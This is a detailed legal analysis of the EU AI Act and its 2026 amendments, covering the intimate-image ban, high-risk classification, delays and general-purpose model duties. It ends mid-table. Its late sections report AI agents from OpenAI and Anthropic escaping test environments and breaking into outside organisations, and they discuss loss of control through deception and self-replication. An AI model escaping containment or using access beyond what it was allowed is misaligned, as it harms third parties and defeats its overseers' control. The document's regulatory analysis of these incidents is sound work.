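The 2021 proposal exempted only military systems. The Council added national security, and the adopted Act exempts AI that states use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever carries out the work, including private contractors.

Governments had a strong legal argument, because the EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state and so limits the Union's power to regulate it. Critics feared that a government could avoid every ban in Article 5 by describing ordinary surveillance as a security matter. The word "exclusively" gives some protection, since a camera network that police also use to catch thieves would not qualify for the exemption. In a 2020 case on phone and internet data, the Court of Justice also held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. However,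 that case did not involve a law with an explicit exemption, and outsiders may struggle to learn what an intelligence agency uses a system for.

### The 2026 ban on intimate images

In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act and postponing some of its high-risk rules, but it proposed no new ban. Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, then produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people, and both Parliament and the Council added a ban to their negotiating positions. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* describes the result as a response to the Grok scandal.

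The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a note of 17 April, shows the two sides' drafts side by side and proposes a compromise. The second trilogue on 28 April ended without a deal. The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2026) contains the next version, from 30 April. The negotiators agreed at the third trilogue in early May, and the final wording is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

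| Version | Which systems | Safeguards that keep an ordinary image generator legal | When using a system is a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council, March | Those "capable of generating, manipulating or reproducing" intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | "Effective" | No separate condition |
| Parliament, March | Those that alter or generate intimate images without consent | "Effective" and continuous | Unless the user had effective safeguards |
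| Compromise, 17 April | Those that generate or manipulate either kind of material | "Reasonable, proportionate and effective [/adequate]" | "[only if intentional, and if two criminal-law directives do not apply]" in substance, still in brackets |
| Compromise, 30 April | The same | "Reasonable and adequate" | Only if producing the material is the purpose |
| Final law, July | The same | "Reasonable and adequate" | The same |

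Dropping "capable" changed little in practice. Almost any image generator can produce a nude, but the Council's draft had already defined a capable system more narrowly, as one either built to produce such material or likely to do so because it lacked safeguards. The final law applies the same two conditions to companies that put a system on the market.

The change from "effective" to "reasonable and adequate" matters more. An image generator might have filters as good as any competitor's, yet still produce a nude picture of a real person once in 200 attempts when users reword their requests. Under the March wording, an authority could have argued that these failures showed the filters were not effective, but under the final wording the company can answer that its filters match the state of the art.

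That answer may not be enough. The law still requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, and under a recital, adequate measures must demonstrably prevent it or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The dispute would then be about whether one failure in 200 is a sufficient reduction. The 17 April recital would have helped the authority because it stated that an outcome was no less reproducible if it took special prompts or repeated attempts, but that sentence had been removed by 30 April.

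The drafts also differed on the burden of proof. Parliament's draft would have banned these systems but exempted companies with effective safeguards, so a company would probably have had to show that its safeguards worked. The Council's draft made the lack of adequate safeguards a condition of the ban. The final law kept this structure, so the authority has to show that the safeguards were inadequate. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* includes a Parliament statement calling the ban on "nudification" apps a key part of its mandate, but more of the final wording came from the Council.

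Some of the Council's wording was also stricter. Its draft covered audio and child sexual abuse material, which Parliament's did not mention, and required consent to be explicit and informed. Parliament removed bracketed text from the April compromise that would have exempted users whose conduct already fell under EU criminal-law directives. That exemption could have left the worst offenders outside the ban.

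The definition of nudity also changed late in the talks. The 30 April recital included intimate parts visible through "wet or otherwise transparent clothing". The Council of the EU's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026), which contains the text agreed in May, omits those words. Neither version covers an app that puts a real woman in an ordinary bikini. The April version clearly covered apps that make the bikini see-through, but under the final version a company could argue that the body is not "exposed".

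Negotiators also removed and later restored a clause saying that editing an existing intimate image without increasing the exposure, for example by changing its background, is not manipulation. Parliament had argued that the recitals already covered this. Restoring the clause to the article probably changed few outcomes, but it gives companies firmer legal ground than a recital would, because recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create rules.

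The ban on use does not cover people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, because the AI Act's rules for users already excluded them before these talks. A teenager at home who makes a fake nude of a classmate does not breach Article 5, although national criminal law may apply. The ban works mainly by keeping such tools off the market.

### Who enforces Article 5

The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to impose fines since August 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Member states had to name their supervisory authorities by then. Denmark did so in time, but Italy followed in September 2025 and others were also late. The 2026 amendment refers to the "delayed establishment of the governance" arrangements at national level. National authorities must report to the Commission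 every year on banned practices they have found and what they did about them. The Act does not require them to publish complaints or pending investigations, so the public may not hear of a case until it ends.

A Hungarian law passed in March 2025 is a real case for testing the facial recognition wording. It let police ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway, which the law treated as a minor offence. Civil liberties groups said this violated Article 5, and the Commission said it was examining the law. Tens of thousands of people marched in Budapest that June, and the police later said they would not fine the participants.

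Attending a banned march is not among the 16 listed offences, so live facial recognition would have been illegal. It is less clear whether comparing photographs with a database counts as live. The guidelines suggest that a delay is significant once the person has probably left the place, so a search during the march could count as live, but one the next day would not. Parliament's 2023 text would have banned both, because the offence was not serious. Under the adopted Act, a search the next day falls in the high-risk tier, whose rules for biometric systems now start only in December 2027. Moving after-the-fact identification out of Article 5 weakened the rule and delayed it by almost three years.

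The new ban made less difference to the scraping of faces, because the EU's general data protection law also applies to it. The Dutch data protection authority had already used that law in September 2024 to fine the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a database of faces from the internet.

The Grok case involved a wider gap, because the 2024 version of Article 5 had no ban that clearly covered intimate images. In January 2026 the Commission opened its investigation of Grok's role on the platform X under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. According to *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026), the new ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It is too recent to have produced any results. If similar images appear now, the Commission could also act under the AI Act, because its AI Office has exclusive authority over systems whose provider also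 built the underlying model, as xAI did with Grok. Parliament wanted national authorities to be able to step in when the AI Office did not act, but the final text does not give them that power over such providers.

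## The EU AI Act's high-risk tier

The AI Act's high-risk tier, just below the banned practices, puts most of its duties on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The provider must manage risks, check the training data for bias, keep documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and show that the system meets the requirements before selling it. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Providers outside the tier have none of these duties, so providers have good reason to care which systems the tier covers.

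### Two routes into the tier

The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the classification rules as adopted in 2024, gives two routes into the high-risk tier. Under one, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by an EU product safety law listed in Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Software that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger could qualify this way.

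The other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections.

### How the automatic rule gained an exemption

Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, every system listed in Annex III was automatically high-risk. Authorities could have applied this rule easily, but it set the same requirements for a program that files incoming job applications as for one that decides whom to interview.

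Both the Council and Parliament wanted to exclude systems that posed no significant risk from the high-risk tier. The Council's position of December 2022 exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision and therefore unlikely to create a significant risk. Under Parliament's position of June 2023, a listed system was high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. ALLAI's *AIA Trilogue Topics* explains that a provider who thought its system posed no such risk could submit a reasoned notification. The national authority then had three months to object.

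In its *AI Act Trilogue Recommendations* (2023), the Polish business group Confederation Lewiatan praised Parliament's version for giving providers the flexibility to justify their position to a supervisory authority.

During the trilogues, negotiators replaced the general test with a list of exemption conditions, known in Brussels as "filters". Parliament's lawyers criticised them in October 2023. According to press reports, the lawyers thought the filters left too much to providers' judgement and would make the law uncertain. When somebody requested the lawyers' opinion, Parliament answered that its Legal Service had given no formal opinion, only an informal paper dated 13 October. The exchange is public under the title *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'*.

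Digital Watch's *EU’s AI Act* reported that, despite the criticism, leading members of Parliament circulated a revised version that largely kept the filters. A note from the Council of the EU (2023) listed the classification rules on the agenda of the fourth trilogue that month, and the exemption became Article 6(3) of the final Act.

A system on the Annex III list is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

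- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done, such as polishing the language of a finished letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. A school might use such a tool to check whether a teacher's marks are out of line.
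- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating documents that an official will then read.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their performance at work.

The lawyers' argument was reasonable, because a provider can easily see whether its system is on a list, but "narrow" and "preparatory" are matters of degree that the provider judges first. The conditions are still firmer than Parliament's original test, which let a company argue directly that its risks were not significant.

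The Commission may add or change conditions if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that listed systems are harmless, and it must delete a condition if such evidence shows that protection requires the deletion. It missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for issuing guidelines with practical examples. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) went out for consultation in May.

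### A tool that sorts job applications

The 2021 list covered systems for recruitment, "notably for advertising vacancies, screening or filtering applications" and evaluating candidates in interviews or tests. The Council changed this to placing *targeted* job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates, and the final Act follows the Council's wording almost exactly. This removed untargeted job advertising from the examples. A tool that sorts applications fits either wording, but how it is treated under the final Act depends on how it sorts them.

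| What the tool does | 2021 proposal | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Files each application under the vacancy it names | High-risk | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Copies degrees and past jobs into a table for a recruiter, who also reads every application | High-risk | Probably exempt, as a preparatory task |
| Rejects applicants who lack a required driving licence | High-risk | Probably high-risk, because it decides who drops out |
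| Scores applicants on how well they are likely to perform and ranks them | High-risk | Always high-risk, because it profiles them |

The ranking tool can do the most harm, and the exemption does not apply to it. A company cannot qualify for the exemption by having a recruiter review the ranking or by calling the ranking preparatory. Under Parliament's 2023 text, the company could have tried to persuade the authority that the risk was not significant.

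The driving-licence filter is harder to classify. A yes-or-no check on a known fact may not count as profiling, and the provider could argue that the filter only carries out the employer's instruction. But if the software overlooks an applicant's licence, the applicant loses the chance of a job without anyone reading the application, so the filter surely has a material influence on the outcome. If the provider still decides that the filter is exempt, it can sell the software without anyone's approval, and an authority has to find the mistake afterwards.

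### Registering the exempted systems

The 2024 Act helped authorities find such mistakes in two ways. A provider that relied on the exemption had to document its assessment before selling the system and give it to authorities on request. It also had to register the system in an EU database, most of which is public.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty to save providers work. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor advised against this in January 2026, saying it would reduce accountability and encourage providers to claim the exemption when they should not. The Council restored the duty in its negotiating position in March. Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes* lists the duty as reinstated in the May agreement, and the law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the Commission's attempt "did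 not survive the legislative process".

The duty returned in a slightly reduced form. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, providers no longer have to enter a short summary of why their system is not high-risk or the countries where it is on sale.

| Version | What a provider must do to use the exemption | Who can learn its reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, 2023 | Notify the national authority, which has three months to object | The authority, automatically |
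| Act of 2024 | Document the assessment and register the system | The public, in summary; the authority, in full on request |
| Commission, November 2025 | Document the assessment | The authority, on request |
| Amended Act, 2026 | Document the assessment and register the system | The authority, on request; the public sees only which condition the provider claims |

None of these edits changes which systems are exempt, but registration greatly affects enforcement, because an authority can hardly request the assessment of a system it doesn't know about. The database lets it look up every recruitment tool whose provider claims to perform a "preparatory task" and ask for the ten least convincing assessments. Otherwise, it would mostly have to wait for complaints, and rejected applicants seldom know what software an employer used.

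Losing the summary affects journalists and campaigners more than authorities, because only authorities can still get the full document. Entries on police and border systems were already in a non-public section of the database.

Registration does not reveal providers that wrongly decide their systems are not on the Annex III list, because they don't register them. Penalties for false claims are also limited. The Act specifically provides for a fine where a provider misclassified a system "in order to circumvent" the rules, so an authority needs evidence of intent. For an honest mistake, the authority would usually order the provider to make the system comply, and fine the provider if it does not.

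### Moving product laws between two lists

Annex I has two sections. Section A lists product laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices, that apply alongside the AI Act's high-risk requirements. For products under the laws in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, most of the Act does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

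In March 2026 Parliament proposed moving every law in Section A to Section B, because manufacturers covered by Section A have to satisfy two sets of rules for the same product. An AI system that misreads a scan is equally dangerous whichever section lists the law on medical devices, but the move would have greatly changed the manufacturer's duties.

In its April note on the revised mandate, the Council of the European Union recorded no support among governments for such a "radical change in the regulatory architecture". It warned that the sectors concerned would escape most of the high-risk rules for years. The presidency offered ways to remove overlaps while leaving the laws where they were, and by the second trilogue this offer had grown into a package of six measures. In its next note, the Council complained that Parliament had seemed "on the verge of accepting this very generous compromise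 package" before deciding that it was not enough.

The same note gave governments four options for how much more to offer Parliament. The mildest offered nothing new. Two would strengthen a mechanism for switching off AI Act duties that a product law already covers, and the last would move the Machinery Regulation to Section B. The final agreement included the strongest version of the mechanism and also moved the Machinery Regulation.

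Under the mechanism, the Commission must specify by August 2027 which duties it will lift, and for which products. It may lift a duty only where the product law offers equal or higher protection. The April drafts required the Commission to do this through implementing acts, which committees of national officials supervise. The final law uses delegated acts, which either Parliament or the Council can block within three months. Parliament therefore gained a veto over the details, in addition to the machinery move.

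One example is a camera system that stops a factory robot when a worker comes too close, assuming it meets the conditions for the product route. Under Section A, its manufacturer would have had to meet the AI Act's requirements directly and could have been fined under the Act. The manufacturer now answers to the machinery authorities, with penalties that each country sets under the Machinery Regulation.

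The worker may end up with much the same protection. The Commission must add to the machinery rules health and safety requirements that reflect those in the AI Act, including those on risk management, human oversight and reporting serious incidents. These must apply by 2 August 2028, the day the AI Act's rules for other products start. This is stricter than the usual arrangement in Section B, where the Commission only has to take the AI Act's requirements "into account" and has no common deadline. But if the Commission is late, the robot will be subject only to the existing machinery rules, while a medical device would be subject to the AI Act.

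### What counts as a safety component

Parliament also wanted fewer AI functions in products to count as safety components. Under the 2024 definition, a component qualified if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure endangered people or property. The amended definition keeps both criteria but adds that a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks. New paragraphs exclude systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, convenience or quality control, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

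The presidency told governments that this would "clearly reduce" the number of high-risk systems, but the reduction may be small. Software that shortens waiting times for a lift is now excluded, though it was hardly a safety component before. Software that speeds up a machine still counts as high-risk if a malfunction could injure the operator. The clearest loss is in the protection of property, which the definition still mentions but the paragraph that brings systems back in does not, since it covers only health and safety. A provider could therefore argue that an efficiency tool is now exempt even if it could wreck a building's heating system, provided nobody would be hurt.

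A less noticeable edit, the removal of an exception for cybersecurity, could matter more. Some wireless products need an outside assessment for reasons unrelated to injury, such as radio interference, and negotiators agreed that this should not make their AI high-risk. Under the draft of 30 April, an assessment required because of hacking risks would still have made the AI high-risk. The agreed text that the Council of the European Union sent to Parliament in May and the final law both omit that exception.

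Suppose a connected smoke alarm uses AI to tell smoke from steam, and needs an outside assessment only because hackers might attack it. The AI is clearly a safety component. It would have been high-risk under the April draft, but not under the final law.

### Sixteen more months

The most far-reaching change in 2026 delayed the high-risk rules without changing the wording of Annex III. The rules for the uses listed there were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reported that Parliament approved the package containing these delays on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The package took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline.

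The new date delays the high-risk duties without renaming, narrowing or relocating the category or shifting its threshold. A tool that ranks job applicants still qualifies as high-risk, but its provider has no high-risk duties until that date.

Supporters of the delay pointed to missing standards. The Act requires, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy. European standards bodies are supposed to turn such words into technical specifications, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply. The standards were late, and so were many national authorities. According to the amending law, keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs. Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot deputy minister who spoke for the Council after the deal, said the deal would reduce companies' "recurring administrative costs".

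The data protection authorities were concerned about postponing the core rules while AI was developing so quickly. They asked legislators to keep the delay as short as possible and to consider leaving some duties, such as transparency, on the original timetable. Digital rights groups objected that people would have to wait longer for protection against systems already in use.

The case for some delay was reasonable, since a small company would have had to guess what an authority that might not yet exist would accept. The case for suspending everything was weaker. A provider can keep logs, and an employer can tell applicants that software is assessing them, without a finished technical standard. The Act also let the Commission issue its own specifications if standards were late. The institutions caused some of the delay themselves, including when the Commission missed its deadline for the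 classification guidelines.

The Commission had proposed tying the start of the Annex III rules to progress on standards. The rules would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that enough support was available, and by December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the Council instead fixed the start at December 2027. Companies can now plan around that date, but the rules will not start sooner if the standards are ready early.

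For some systems the delay will be permanent. The rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. The amending law explains that selling a single unit in time is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. This arrangement dates from 2024, but the postponement gives providers 16 more months to use it:

| Applicant-ranking tool, never significantly redesigned | Under the original date | Under the new date |
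|---|---|---|
| First sold in June 2026 | No high-risk duties | No high-risk duties |
| First sold in March 2027 | All duties from the first sale | No high-risk duties |
| First sold in January 2028 | All duties from the first sale | All duties from the first sale |

Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private employer could use the March 2027 tool indefinitely. In practice, many providers update their software often enough to lose this protection, although the law does not say how large an update must be to have this effect.

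If the March 2027 tool unfairly rejected older applicants, they could still sue the employer for discrimination or complain to a data protection authority. But they would not have the records and bias checks that the AI Act would have required, which might have shown what went wrong. An AI Act authority might not have stepped in even under the original date, since many of them started work late.

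## From foundation models to systemic risk: EU rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act's bans and high-risk tier depend on what a system is for. A large language model's purpose is hard to specify because customers can adapt it to tasks from writing code to giving medical advice, as Teichmann explains in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for such models. Over the next two years, negotiators gave them three names and attached different duties to each.

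### Three names for much the same models

The Council settled its text in December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The text referred to "general purpose AI systems" and treated them as possible components of high-risk systems. In June 2023 Parliament chose "foundation models", a term that Stanford researchers had coined two years earlier. The final Act refers to "general-purpose AI models" and puts the most capable ones in a separate category, models "with systemic risk".

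| Text | Name | What falls inside | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council, December 2022 | General purpose AI system | Systems with generally applicable functions, such as translation or image recognition, that customers may put to high-risk uses | The high-risk requirements, once the Commission had adapted them |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Foundation model | Models trained on broad data at scale and adaptable to many tasks | Reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, democracy and the environment; check training data; register the model |
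| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Foundation model | The same models | Publish a description of the model and follow a code of conduct, with no penalties at first |
| Adopted Act, 2024 | General-purpose AI model | Models that perform a wide range of distinct tasks | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
| Adopted Act, 2024 | The same, "with systemic risk" | Models with "high impact capabilities", or that the Commission designates | All of the above, plus model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |

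Under the Council's version, a provider could avoid the requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith. Parliament removed this exemption by attaching duties to the model itself, whatever customers did with it.

France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models in a joint paper in November 2023. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, and argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology. They also worried that binding rules would hold back European developers such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Supporters of binding rules answered that a small company building a product on somebody else's model cannot retrain it to remove a dangerous ability. Parliament's representatives had already walked out of a meeting that month over attempts to leave foundation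 models out of the law.

The December deal combined parts of both sides' positions. It kept codes, as "codes of practice" that providers can follow to show compliance, but the duties behind them are binding and the Commission can impose fines.

Parliament's definition of a foundation model and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model cover nearly the same things, so the new name changed little, while the split into two tiers changed much more. Under Parliament's text, a developer that trained a chatbot with a fifth of the computing power that marks the upper tier would have had to look for and reduce foreseeable risks, but under the Act it normally has to provide only documentation and a copyright policy. The Act does require developers of the largest models to report serious incidents, which Parliament had not required for foundation models as such.

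### The threshold of 10^25 operations

A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since that is difficult to measure, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, the additions and multiplications that a computer performs (European Commission, *Article 51*, online copy of the rule as amended in July 2026).

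A common approximation of training computation multiplies the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal values) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the Act's threshold of 10^25. With 20 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it. The Act counts cumulative training computation, so further training after the first run can also take a model over the threshold.

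This trigger is useful because a developer knows the number before it starts training. A US executive order of October 2023 also used computation to trigger its reporting duty, but set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. The drawback is that computation measures the resources used to train a model rather than its capabilities. Better training methods can produce a dangerous model below the threshold, while a model that was among the best in 2023 may be unremarkable by 2026 and still be above it. The Commission can change the threshold, and must do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but it was still 10^25 in the July 2026 text.

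The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure for classifying a model. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. A company planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations therefore cannot wait until the run is over to notify the Commission. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds that the provider hasn't substantiated these arguments well enough, the model stays in the category.

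This is stricter than the exemption from the high-risk tier because the provider has to persuade the regulator. Under that exemption, the provider decides first and an authority may check later.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of the rules, lists criteria including the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel can issue an alert by simple majority. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

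The exact threshold matters less because the Commission can also designate models that fall below it. A developer that stops training at 9.9 × 10^24 operations avoids the presumption but can still end up with the same duties, though the Commission must first notice the model and justify designating it.

### Which risks a provider must assess

The Act requires upper-tier providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but gives no fixed list of them. It defines them broadly, as risks specific to high-impact capabilities that can have large effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The list of risks that every provider must study comes from the Code of Practice. Independent experts selected by the Commission's AI Office, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote three drafts of the Code between November 2024 and March 2025 and a final version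 in July 2025.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
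| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | Depends on the provider's assessment |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory | A source of other risks | A source of other risks | A source of other risks |
| Other risks to health, rights, democracy or the environment | Optional | Optional | Optional | Depend on the provider's assessment |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the four surviving mandatory risks as ones that providers must always assess. The final Code words them roughly as follows:

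- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks come from enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier for malicious people to obtain.
- Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Deception and self-replication are among the possible causes.
- Cyber offence means enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure.
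- Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs, with large populations or important decision-makers as the targets.

Several of these categories became narrower during drafting. The first draft covered offensive cyber capabilities such as finding vulnerabilities, without requiring scale or sophistication. It also listed large-scale misinformation and loss of trust in the media under manipulation, whereas the final wording focuses on deliberate influence. Manipulation still remained mandatory in the Code after OpenAI dropped persuasion from the categories it tracked under its own framework that April.

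Automated AI research was mostly moved to a different part of the Code. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum for the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) notes that the final Code lists the ability to automate such research among the sources of systemic risk. Providers must still consider it, but as a possible cause of another risk, such as loss of control.

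The most heated dispute was over discrimination. Technology companies and their trade associations wanted a short list of risks tied to dangerous capabilities, and complained that the drafts went beyond the Act. The Act's text gave them an argument, because it requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and even a small, old model can discriminate against job applicants.

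Civil society groups replied that the same definition mentions fundamental rights, and that one of the Act's recitals gives discriminatory content as an example of systemic risk. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process in March 2025 because the draft did not require providers to assess risks to reliable information. Several of Parliament's AI Act negotiators, including Brando Benifei, told the Commission that it was undemocratic to use a code to narrow what legislators had agreed in a law.

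In the opening pages of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs argued for stricter measures where the risk of severe harm is higher or uncertain, and for measures specific enough that providers know how to meet them. They wrote that a missing measure "does not absolve providers" of their duty to deal with systemic risks. By then they had received 427 submissions to the first consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

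I.e. on the chairs' reading, taking discrimination off the mandatory list did not take it out of the Act.

That reading is legally sound, but a company is more likely to test for a risk listed in the Code than for one it must identify on its own.

The European Commission's final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) partly reversed the third draft, under which providers selected the risks that were "significant enough to warrant further assessment". Providers must now compile a list of risks that could be systemic, analyse it, and then identify those that are. ALLAI (2025) points out that the list has to draw on broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights and societal well-being. A provider can still conclude that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk, but only after considering it.

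There is a reasonable case for dealing with discrimination where it happens, in hiring or lending, because testing the model alone may reveal little about how an employer uses it. The high-risk tier was supposed to do that, but legislators have postponed its rules to December 2027. For now, neither those rules nor the rules for general-purpose models always require a provider to test a hiring tool's underlying model for bias.

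Returning to an earlier draft of the Code would not have forced xAI to assess the risk of sexualised images like those Grok produced around the start of 2026. xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter, but no draft had put intimate images on the mandatory list. The Commission also had no power at the time to enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

### Signatures and enforcement

Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe.

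Meta must still comply with the Act despite refusing to sign the code of practice. A company that has not signed must show in some other way that it meets its duties, and signing does not conclusively prove compliance. The practical benefit of signing is that the company and the AI Office start from the same description of what a proper risk assessment contains.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, require safeguards, and restrict or recall a model on the EU market. The maximum fine is the same as for breaches of the high-risk rules.

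The first serious test came from two incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The Commission was talking to both companies by early August, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

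Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests included questions about whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. On 9 October, the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

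Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson who said the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. As of 6 December, it had announced no formal proceedings.

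The changes to the risk list make little difference to these cases. Lawyers could argue about whether breaking into three organisations is a "large-scale" attack under the final wording on cyber offence, a question that would not have arisen under the first draft. But an agent that leaves its test environment also raises the risk of loss of control, which was mandatory in every version. It is harder to determine whether the Act covers the tests at all.

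### Does the research exemption cover a test that goes wrong?

Two provisions exempt research. Article 2(6) excludes models "specifically developed" and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are on the market.

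The companies' best argument is that both incidents happened during testing. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, says the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market and putting them into service, so applying its powers to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". OpenAI's case is especially awkward for the Commission because the company's own technical report attributes the broadest confirmed role in the incident to an internal-only research model, as *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes.

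The Commission holds that providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The AI Act gives this view some support. Article 55 covers risks that may stem from a model's development, and a provider must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that training will cross the threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed a Code whose first recital refers to measures during development, before a model is on the market.

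However, Pistillo warns against confusing the question of what a provider must do before releasing a model that the Act covers with the question of whether the Act covers a model that the provider never releases. The Commission's lifecycle argument is strong on the first question but does not settle the second, and a voluntary code cannot extend the law's scope.

Pistillo offers another argument for covering models that stay inside the company. A developer's staff usually work with a model as part of a larger system, such as a coding agent with access to files and the internet. If the developer makes that system available for its own use in the EU, it has arguably put the system into service. Under Recital 97, the model inside the system then counts as placed on the market.

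The same recital has an exception for purely internal processes. The law firm Weil reads it to mean that the Act generally does not apply to internal use, unless the model is essential for providing a product or service or affects individuals' rights. A research model that helps build the next commercial one might count as essential for providing a product. An agent that exposed personal data might affect individuals' rights, although it is unclear whether an accident counts as a use.

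The exemption for scientific research is narrower than its name suggests. Pistillo emphasises the words "specifically" and "sole", which exclude a model that the company also uses for ordinary work. The memorandum distinguishes scientific from product research by analogy with the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By that analogy, a small model trained only to study deception would be exempt, but work on improving a commercial model would not. Pistillo admits that the analogy is limited, since some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous.

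Article 2(8) also states that the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. If an agent breaks into a real company during a test that its developer meant to keep in a simulation, the developer can argue that the test did not meet this definition.

| Model in the test | Likely position under the Act |
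|---|---|
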